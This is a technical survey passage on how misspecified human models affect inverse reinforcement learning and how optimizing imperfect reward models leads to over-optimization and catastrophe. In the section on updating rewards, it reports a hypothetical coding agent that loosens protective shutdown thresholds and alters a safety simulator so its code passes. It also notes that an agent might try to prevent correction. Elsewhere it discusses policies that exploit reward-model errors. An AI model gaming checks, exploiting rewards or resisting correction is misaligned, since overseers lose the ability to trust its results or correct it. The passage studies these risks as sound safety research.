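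Shaping a reward under one discount rate moves reward between times so that the gains and losses cancel exactly. Under a different rate, a small fraction of the moved reward doesn't cancel, and that fraction can outweigh everything else if enough reward is moved. Such a mismatch in rates could easily arise with real people, because published estimates of human discount rates vary widely.

Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect. If an action leads to each of two places half the time, and the rewards there are +100 and −100, the average reward is 0. If the chance of reaching the first place is actually 51%, the average is 2. Skalse and Abate also describe two rewards that are indistinguishable on a slippery floor, where moving right is optimal under both, but that make opposite directions optimal on a dry floor.

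In contrast, any error in the temperature is harmless by this measure. If someone's β is 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, it infers twice the true reward, which ranks every policy the same way. The reward's scale would still matter to a developer who trains a policy with a KL penalty, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

### Why the two analyses do not conflict

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will give better rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors can ruin the inference. Both sets of theorems can be true because they measure different errors under different assumptions:

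| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between rewards | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
| What the guarantee covers | Average over data, at the true reward | Every pair of allowed rewards |
| Allowed rewards | Bounded, with a unique best fit | All rewards, in the discount and dynamics results |
| Wrong temperature | Can cause a large error | Causes no error |
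| Slightly wrong discount rate | Causes a small error if c is not too small | Can reverse the ranking of policies |

In the walker example, the discount rate's effect on the inferred reward depends on which rewards are allowed. If u, v and the reward for the direct route are all unknown, c is zero and the bound of Hong and colleagues is infinite, so it doesn't rule out the reversal that Skalse and Abate describe. If the developer knows that the park gives no reward and only the direct route's value is unknown, the shaped rewards are not allowed, so the discount rate has no effect.

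A limit on the size of rewards also helps. If no reward is larger than 10, a discount error of 0.01 changes the value of the park route by at most 0.1, too little to reverse a preference of 1. In this example, a developer needs the discount error times the largest possible later reward to be smaller than the difference in value that matters. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

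### Options that people never considered

The error in a behavioural model can also be much larger than it sounds. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies algorithms that are wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright packaging because they did not notice a larger, cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like bright packaging and high prices.

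If the cheaper packet is really better by 2, the Boltzmann model with a β of 1 gives the shopper a 12% chance of choosing the expensive one. The shopper always chooses it, so the KL divergence is 2.1, almost 8,000 times the divergence caused by the 2% inattention in the earlier example. Hong and colleagues' bound would then allow almost any error in the inferred reward.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids with lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes available to them. Most mistakes made no difference, and the median loss was zero for every kind of wrong list. Losses were largest when the person did not have the best route and the robot's list left out some of the routes the person did have. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list included all of the person's routes. In one case, the person chose the better of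 two bad routes, but it was the longest route on the robot's list and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options.

They also prove that some mistakes cancel on average. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and each list is equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, the expected loss is zero, though a developer with one robot and one wrong list can still incur a loss.

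Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that the kind of error often matters more than its degree. They simulated people with various biases and then inferred their rewards using the Boltzmann model. The results were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. For example, a person who plans only four steps ahead may head for a small reward nearby because they don't consider a larger one farther away. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the distant reward is not much larger.

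When the algorithm assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than with the Boltzmann model. This included errors in the discount rate. That result does not necessarily contradict Skalse and Abate, because Chan and colleagues allowed only a small, fixed set of rewards in these simulations, which rules out most shaped versions of a reward.

### Restricting the rewards

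Recent work on IRL has focused on removing the ambiguity that makes small errors dangerous. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes the developer knows the reward for one action in every state, called the anchor action, and proves that the other rewards are then uniquely determined. For the walker, this means knowing the rewards for the direct route and for leaving the park. If leaving the park gives a reward of 10, the discount error of 0.01 changes the inferred reward for entering it by only 0.1.

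Such an assumption always produces an answer, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when people do not follow the assumed model, the unique reward it picks out may not be their own. An anchor with the wrong value also leads to a wrong reward.

Some methods work only if rewards are bounded. One cautious method chooses a policy for a new environment that performs as well as possible under the worst reward consistent with the observed behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which every policy has an infinite worst-case loss unless rewards are bounded.

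Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for a single c. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they count an error in the weights only as far as it affects behaviour, so shaping adds nothing to the error. They prove that the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, even if no allowed reward explains the behaviour. But in that case the error is the distance from the best-fitting reward, which may be far from what the person wants.

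Researchers do not always have to guess the discount rate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes results showing that data can determine it if rewards meet certain restrictions or if the algorithm observes experts with different planning horizons.

### Watching people in several environments

A developer can also remove ambiguity by observing the same person under different dynamics. Suppose that on some days a shortcut takes the walker from the park entrance straight to the shop half the time, so they collect the reward for leaving the park only half as often. With rewards of 190 and −200, the park route would now be worth 95, and the walker would almost always take it. A walker who gets nothing from the park would still prefer the direct route, so observing that preference would rule those rewards out.

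Comparing the two situations also makes the discount error nearly harmless. If the algorithm assumes a discount rate of 0.95 and the true rate is 0.94, it infers a reward for leaving the park that is 0.94/0.95, or 98.9%, of the true one. It infers the exact difference between the rewards for entering the park and for taking the direct route.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that selects the training environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They assume a bounded reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Their guarantee for a new environment has two terms. The first shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The second depends on parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but are not revealed by any training environment,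 so more demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce it.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss across 1,000 new environments. The training environments varied in how much each revealed about the others. This worst loss averaged 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.20 when the method took ten environments in turn, and 0.13 when it actively chose among them. In another experiment, the active method often chose mazes in which the simulated demonstrator could not reach the goals. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was better than the others.

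These demonstrators followed the assumed behavioural model exactly, so the experiments show that varied environments reduce ambiguity but don't test whether the method tolerates wrong models. Villin and colleagues extend the theory to demonstrators who depart from the model, with an added error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrators are.

### Premises a developer can check

Before collecting any data, a developer can calculate how much the behaviour predicted by the assumed model responds to each change in the reward. If a change has no effect on the predicted behaviour, the data will not distinguish the rewards before and after it. The developer can then add environments, fix the values of some rewards or limit their size. The calculation does not show whether the true reward is still among those allowed.

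The premise about people is harder to check, because the bound of Hong and colleagues depends on the KL divergence at the true reward, and the true reward is unknown. A good fit to the observed behaviour is not evidence that the divergence is small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is exactly what the maximum causal entropy model predicts for some reward, so the model can fit such behaviour perfectly however people make decisions. Testing the model requires information about the reward from another source. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known, and a developer could use such tasks to compare the model's predictions with what people do. The result would apply to other tasks only if people make similar mistakes there.

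## What happens when a slightly wrong reward is optimized hard?

Developers learn a reward from comparisons or infer it from behaviour, then use it to select outputs or train a policy. This reward will usually be somewhat wrong. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. With learned rewards, this is called over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

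An error that is small on average can matter a great deal because selection favours unusual outputs. If best-of-N sampling generates 64 responses, the one it keeps comes from the top 1% of the score distribution 47% of the time. A fault that affects only that top 1% barely changes a reward model's average accuracy, but it affects nearly half of the responses that users see. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a limit on the effect. If the scores mislead only for the top fraction δ of responses, the fault changes the average quality of the selected response by at most

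1 − (1 − δ)^N

times the gap between the best and worst possible quality. When δ is 0.001, that is 1% of the gap for 10 responses and 63% for 1,000. For any fixed N this is a stability bound, but it gives little assurance once N is close to 1/δ.

### Light and heavy tails

Suppose an output's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). An output with a score of t then has an expected true value of t/2, because value and error contribute equally on average. High scores therefore tend to overstate the true value, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average.

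This conclusion depends on how quickly the error's tail, the chance of an error above t, shrinks as t grows. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ct) with c above zero, and light otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while a tail of 1/t² is heavy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the value, and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value of outputs that score above t approaches the average value of all outputs as t grows. (The proof uses a slightly stricter definition of "heavy".) A very high score then nearly always comes from a very large error, because an equally large value is much rarer.

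For example, suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that correct answers have a value of 1 and wrong ones a value of 0. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is correct, for three distributions of the error:

| Error | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 92% | 99.99% | Nearly 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
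| Student-t (tail proportional to 1/t³) | 75% | 75% | 60% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove that the same three patterns occur whenever the value has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. In their simulations, selecting from more candidates, up to 512, eventually made results worse when the error had a tail of 1/t⁶ or heavier. With a tail of 1/t³⁰, results were still improving at 512, although the theorem implies that they must eventually decline. A developer who sees quality rise up to some number of candidates therefore can't assume it will keep rising.

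### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that it may fail if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. For any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the limit. If the true value has a light tail, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is very small, so almost all the extra reward is error.

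Suppose that the starting policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t². A score above 1,000,000 then has a probability of 10⁻¹². If a new policy raises this probability to 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before, its average score is at least 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. (It is actually about 2,000, because scores above a million average two million under this distribution.) The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02.

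With a higher threshold, the policy can reach a high average score with even less KL divergence. If the policy scores above a trillion with probability 10⁻⁸, the average score is at least 10,000 and the KL divergence is about 0.0000004.

With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), raising the probability of scores above a million to 0.001 brings the average score to about 1,000, with a KL divergence of about 1,000. This is close to the minimum, since any policy with an average score of 1,000 has a KL divergence of at least 992.

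The theorem shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true value might increase too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy that already exploits errors in the reward could then earn more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme. This would add divergence, which the policy could offset by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall.

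If the error has a light tail and is independent of the value, the penalty works well. In the formula for the best RLHF policy, the factor e^(r(y)/β) splits into e^(value/β) times e^(error/β). Because value and error are independent, the value rises exactly as it would if the reward contained no error. For instance, when both are standard normal, the average value under the best policy is 1/β, so a weaker penalty gives better outputs. Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light tails, but it requires tails thinner than every exponential. With an exponential tail and a small enough β, the reward can outgrow the penalty without limit, so no best policy exists.

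### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia-1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched by optimization for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails would instead allow a large gain in reward with little KL divergence.

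Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the top 20% of scores from a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, closely follow a normal curve on competition mathematics questions, even where the rest of the distribution does not. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, so its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails that range from light to heavy depending on the prompt. This does not contradict the other results, because the paper rescales rewards to between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy if many responses score close to the maximum.

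Estimates of tails are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used a classifier that outputs probabilities to score the toxicity of text from four language models. The scores appeared to have very heavy tails, but the tails were light after Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make its tail much heavier, but the difference almost disappeared with 30,000 prompts. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether small changes to the definition of the tail would change their estimates.

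Even a careful estimate covers only the scores that researchers have sampled. The trade in the example uses outputs with a starting probability of one in a trillion, and researchers can learn almost nothing about those from 30,000 samples. The optimized search reached much rarer sequences, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

### Light-tailed errors that still do harm

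Over-optimization happens even though measured tails are mostly light. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes Gao and colleagues' finding that, beyond a certain KL divergence, a separate measure of quality fell while the reward kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error in those experiments depended on the true value, which would violate the independence assumption behind their own positive result.

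Suppose again that half of all answers are correct. Scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. The errors average zero in both groups and have light tails. An answer that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being correct, but the chance falls to 14% at a score of 4 and to less than 0.1% at a score of 6. Wrong answers get nearly all the highest scores because their scores vary more. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors of this kind, best-of-N can do worse than choosing an answer at random.

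Something similar may occur in practice. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that several top-ranked reward models gave correct answers higher scores on average, but that the scores of wrong answers often varied more. It is less clear how often this makes accuracy fall as more responses are sampled. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues with up to 1,024 responses per question, accuracy under best-of-N typically rose and then fell. Gui and colleagues rarely found such declines in public data for 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, and all the declines were in code generation. But those data had only 32 responses per prompt, which may be too few to reveal a later decline. In a mathematics experiment with up to 256 responses, selection by a reward model that was given the answers but not the questions was most accurate with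 4 responses and 6 percentage points less accurate with 256.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example in which optimization lowers the rate of acceptable outputs. A model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | Chance of being acceptable | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 90% | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 60% | 0.48 |
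| C | 2% | 40% | 0.64 |

At the start, 74.3% of outputs are acceptable, and reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, so the reward looks like a good guide. But it is slightly too high for the rare output C. These are the results of training with different KL penalties:

| Penalty weight β | Average reward | Probability of C | Acceptable outputs | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.552 | 2% | 74.3% | 0 |
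| 0.1 | 0.594 | 4% | 82.4% | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.620 | 7% | 86.1% | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 23% | 78.4% | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 69% | 55.5% | 2.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 100% | 40.0% | 3.91 |

Moderate optimization helps because it mainly replaces B with A, but stronger optimization replaces A with C. The average reward rises with each row of the table, so it doesn't show when the decline begins.

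### When an imperfect objective leads to catastrophe

Output C is disappointing but not disastrous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimizing an imperfect reward leads to disaster. In their model, a designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for every outcome and gives an agent an approximate reward. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximizes the approximate reward.

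They call performance catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a chosen threshold V, which lies between two baselines. The first is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained network has such a policy, and it will probably fall over and do nothing useful or terrible. The second is the best expected true reward from perfectly optimizing a reward that contains no information about what the designer wants. They expect this to be far worse, because a very capable agent would rearrange the world for arbitrary ends.

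The main theorem says how much the approximate reward must reveal about the true one to avoid catastrophe. Let b be the arbitrary-reward baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Let p be the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. The approximate reward must then contain at least

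(1/p) · KL(V‖b)

bits of information about the true reward, where KL(V‖b) compares two yes-or-no distributions in which "yes" has probability V and b. If V is 0.5 and b is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits. A single comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so that would take 4 billion comparisons, unless some of the information came from elsewhere, such as text people have written. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For a coding agent, an outcome is an entire history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and no single history is likely to be attainable.

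The theorem's assumptions are also idealized. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent random draws, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about the others. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a reward but still assumes that the groups are independent, which Marklund and colleagues consider unlikely ever to hold exactly. Reward models are useful only because similar outcomes tend to have similar values, so assuming independence probably makes the problem look harder than it is. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment. When these conditions fail, the theorem does not establish whether the result will be catastrophic or safe.

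*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent's values and human values disagree, rather than counting bits. It calls an agent's values η-catastrophic if optimizing them ever more strongly brings the expected human value to η or below, whatever the starting point and optimization method. In its railway example, people value four settings of two switches at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash if it optimizes strongly enough.

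The theorem for continuous worlds covers human values that vary smoothly between 0 and 1. For any tolerance α and any probability β above zero, there are agent values that differ from the human ones by more than α with a probability below β, yet optimizing them leads to the worst possible outcome. The proof constructs these agent values by adding a very narrow spike to the human values at the worst state. Therefore, no stability bound based only on average disagreement can limit the harm from unlimited optimization.

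A reward can include everything people care about and still weight those things wrongly. A restaurant's agent might correctly value both meals served and customer satisfaction, but give too much weight to meals. A combination of outcomes is efficient if it can't improve on one count without getting worse on another. Cross and colleagues prove that an agent with the wrong weights could push human value down to η exactly when people value some efficient combination at η or less. Serving as many meals as possible to completely dissatisfied customers is efficient in this sense.

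These theorems show that some values within the allowed error are catastrophic, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that the spike is not particularly natural, and that estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the values training produces.

### Stopping early

Developers can try to stop optimization before quality falls. In Gans's example, a β near 0.03 would work well. But they need a separate measure of quality, because neither the reward nor the KL divergence shows the decline. *Evaluation Blindness* warns that developers often skip this measurement or make it only at the end of training.

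Stopping at the first measured decline also assumes that quality has only one peak. If it has more, a developer may stop too soon. Gui and colleagues prove that quality has a single peak under best-of-N if the average quality of responses, plotted against the rank of their scores, rises to a single peak and then falls. Stopping early also requires the decline to be gradual enough to notice and the first bad outputs to be tolerable. They may be tolerable if they are mathematics answers that nobody has acted on, but not if they are the actions of an agent that controls a power grid.

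### Staying close to the starting model

A penalty for moving away from the starting model relies on that model being acceptable and on the chosen measure of distance limiting the errors that matter. KL divergence only weakly limits how much more likely a very rare output can become. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the starting model can raise an output's probability from one in a trillion to 39%.

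The chi-squared divergence is much stricter. It is the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over outputs from the new policy, minus 1. With a chi-squared divergence of 10, the same output can have a probability of only about three in a million. The divergence also gives a stability bound, which Hsu and colleagues use. The average size of the error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the starting policy, where χ² is the divergence. For a divergence of 10, the factor is 3.3. But if the error has a tail of 1/t², its root-mean-square is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the average error. In their experiments, a method based on this divergence avoided over-optimization but stopped improving early, so it missed gains where the reward was reliable.

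Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. If a quantilizer chooses from the top 1% of a starting model's outputs, no output becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so the average size of the error is at most 100 times what it was. This bound holds for any distribution of errors with a finite average, but it is useful only if the original average error was very small.

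Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits of information the designer can supply, some approximate reward, combined with a KL penalty of the right strength to limit optimization, does better than acting without information. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires that some of the best uninformed policies be better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength. Its KL penalty also measures distance from policies that contain no information about the environment, whereas developers start from language models that contain a great deal.

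### Updating the reward during training

Marklund and colleagues think a promising alternative is to keep correcting the reward while the agent learns. The designer can give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from the environment. Their main theorem assumes a fixed reward, so it does not apply here.

In Gans's example, a single correction to the reward for C would solve the problem. But if the 2% consisted of a thousand different bad outputs with the same excessive reward, correcting one would leave 999 for the policy to exploit. Updating the reward therefore works only if corrections generalize to similar outputs or arrive faster than the policy finds new errors.

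Continual updating also requires people to recognize a bad outcome in time. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that a power company rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer would see both measures improve until a major blackout. Cross and colleagues add that an agent that maximizes its own values might try to prevent the correction. Marklund and colleagues leave open the conditions under which continual updating would avert catastrophe.

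## How can the size and effect of a violation be measured?

Developers can find out in five steps whether a guarantee with a false assumption still supports a conclusion:

1. Replace the assumption with a quantity that is zero when the assumption holds and grows as the real system departs from it.
2. Estimate that quantity for the real system, with a range that reflects the uncertainty.
3. Work out how much of the guaranteed property a violation of a given size can destroy.
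4. Find the tipping point, which is the smallest violation that would overturn the conclusion.
5. Compare the tipping point with the estimated range.

If the whole range is below the tipping point, the guarantee supports the conclusion. If the whole range is above it, the guarantee gives no support, although the conclusion may still be true. If the tipping point falls inside the range, developers need better data or a weaker conclusion.

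### Turning an assumption into a number

Researchers usually state an assumption as something that is either true or false. The table gives a measurable quantity for four assumptions:

| Assumption | Quantity that is zero when it holds | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure leaves nothing for nonlinear readers | How much the best possible reader beats a constant guess | Train many kinds of reader |
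| People follow the Bradley-Terry model | Distance from real choice rates to the closest Bradley-Terry rates | Repeat comparisons of the same pairs |
| People discount the future at the assumed rate | Difference between the assumed and real rates | Observe choices with known rewards |
| Deployment resembles testing | Distance between the two distributions of cases | Train classifiers to tell them apart |

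*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) defines a separation distance between the real choice rates and the closest rates that any set of rewards could produce under the Bradley-Terry model. Up to a constant factor, it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of rates. In the earlier example of three annotator groups whose majorities form a cycle, the real rates are 1/3 and 2/3, and the closest Bradley-Terry rates are all 1/2. Each of the six rates, counting both orders of each pair, is off by 1/6, so the distance is √(6/36), or 0.41. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) extends the approach to other models in which each response has a fixed score and random noise decides close cases.

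Both papers use the distance in a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the data differ from a model's predictions by more than chance can explain. The result depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the violation. For example, the Bradley-Terry model might predict that people choose A over C 88.1% of the time. If the real rate is 87%, a test with 50,000 comparisons will almost certainly reject the model. If the real rate is 80%, a test with 20 comparisons will fail to detect the violation about four times in five.

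*Assumption-checking rather than (just) testing* warns that tests on large samples often flag tiny deviations that do not matter. An estimate with a range avoids this problem. With 50,000 comparisons, the developer would learn that the prediction is wrong by about 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. If 16 of 20 people chose A, the real rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the test's failure to reject the model is very weak evidence that the model is right.

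### How much a more flexible model gains

Another way to measure a violation is to compare the restricted model with a more flexible one on data that neither has seen. Economists use this comparison to measure how much of the predictable variation in behaviour a theory captures, which *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls the theory's completeness. In the version given by *Theory as data compression* (2026), it is

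(baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

Suppose a constant guess has a loss of 0.693 on new preference data, the best Bradley-Terry model 0.600, and the best possible model 0.580. The Bradley-Terry model then achieves 0.093 of the possible 0.113 reduction in loss, so its completeness is 82%. For the three groups of annotators, its completeness is zero because the fitted rewards predict no better than chance.

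Researchers usually don't know the lowest possible error, so they substitute the error of a flexible machine learning model. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cautions that such a model might have a lower error with more data. The comparison can therefore make the restricted model look more complete than it is.

High completeness also means little if the model could have fitted any data. *Theory as data compression* describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, based on how well the model fits artificial datasets. With no limits on the reward, the maximum causal entropy model fits almost any policy perfectly, so its completeness would be 100% no matter how people made decisions.

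### Control tasks for probes

A flexible probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, not because the network represents the concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing which tag belongs to which word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

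| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorizing, so its extra accuracy is not evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to identify.

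*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that accuracy on a control task depends on the network's activations as well as on the probe. Its own probing method got 74.5% on random tags and 94.3% on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the study, although a different comparison in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper traces this contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot contain information about random labels. But activations that identify a word also help a probe look up its random tag.

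A control task also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROCs were higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position alone could not explain the real probes' success.

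*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the concept. Nyoma's probes for lies would probably have done badly on random labels, and so would have looked selective, even if they had learned only to recognize the fiction game in the prompts.

### From the size of a violation to its effect

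A stability bound is the most direct way to turn the size of a violation into a limit on its effect. One of the simplest uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it equals

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

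Suppose a monitor misses 2% of harmful requests in testing, and the harmful requests in deployment differ from those in the test by a total variation distance of 0.05. The probability of any event, including a miss, can then differ by at most 0.05 between testing and deployment, so the monitor misses at most 7% of harmful requests in deployment. It would miss exactly 7% if 5% of the requests, all of which it would have caught, were replaced by a new kind that it always misses. If the developer can accept a miss rate of up to 10%, the tipping point is a distance of 0.08, above which the miss rate could exceed 10%.

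The 2% is an estimate. If the monitor missed 20 of 1,000 test requests, its true miss rate on such requests could be as high as 3.1% at the 95% confidence level, which lowers the tipping point to 0.069. Differences can also add up. If the test requests are within 0.05 of last year's traffic, and this year's traffic is within 0.04 of last year's, the test requests could be as far as 0.09 from this year's traffic.

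Where no bound exists, researchers can simulate violations of known size and measure their effect. Statisticians have long done this for the t-test, which compares averages and assumes that the data follow a bell curve. When no difference exists, the test should still report one 5% of the time. In simulations for *Data Quality and Performance Classification in Multisectoral Nutrition Monitoring*, the rate was 6.2% for skewed data and 7.1% for heavy-tailed data when each sample had four observations. The effect almost disappeared with ten or more observations, where the rate was about 5%.

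Expert advice on whether to check for normality varies widely. *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* contrasts a textbook that does not recommend checking it with an article that lists it among the assumptions researchers should always test.

A developer can do the same for a preference model by simulating annotators who choose at random 2%, 5% and 10% of the time, training a reward model on each set of choices, and comparing the learned rewards with those used in the simulation. This measures the effect of only the simulated kind of error, so simulating random choices would not show the effect of annotators who overlook an option.

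Developers can also test the guaranteed property directly instead of estimating violations. After erasing a concept, they can train nonlinear readers to find it. After deploying a monitor, they can have people review a random sample of requests and count the harmful ones the monitor missed. The result reflects the combined effect of all violations, but only under the conditions tested. Such tests can also take a lot of work. If one request in a thousand is harmful, people have to review about a million to find a thousand harmful ones. The test also has to measure the right property, since a reader's overall score may not reveal leakage among patients with the same diagnosis.

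### Why the distance is hard to estimate for text

For text, samples can show that the total variation (TV) distance is large but rarely that it is small. Suppose a classifier must label a request as coming from testing or deployment, and the two are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, so, as *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) points out, an error rate of e shows that the distance is at least 1 − 2e. An error rate of 45% puts the distance at 0.10 or more, above the monitor's tipping point of 0.08. But an error rate of 50% does not show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might find a difference.

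*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives estimates that account for the limited number of samples. These are also lower bounds, but a developer who wants to rely on the 7% figure needs an upper bound.

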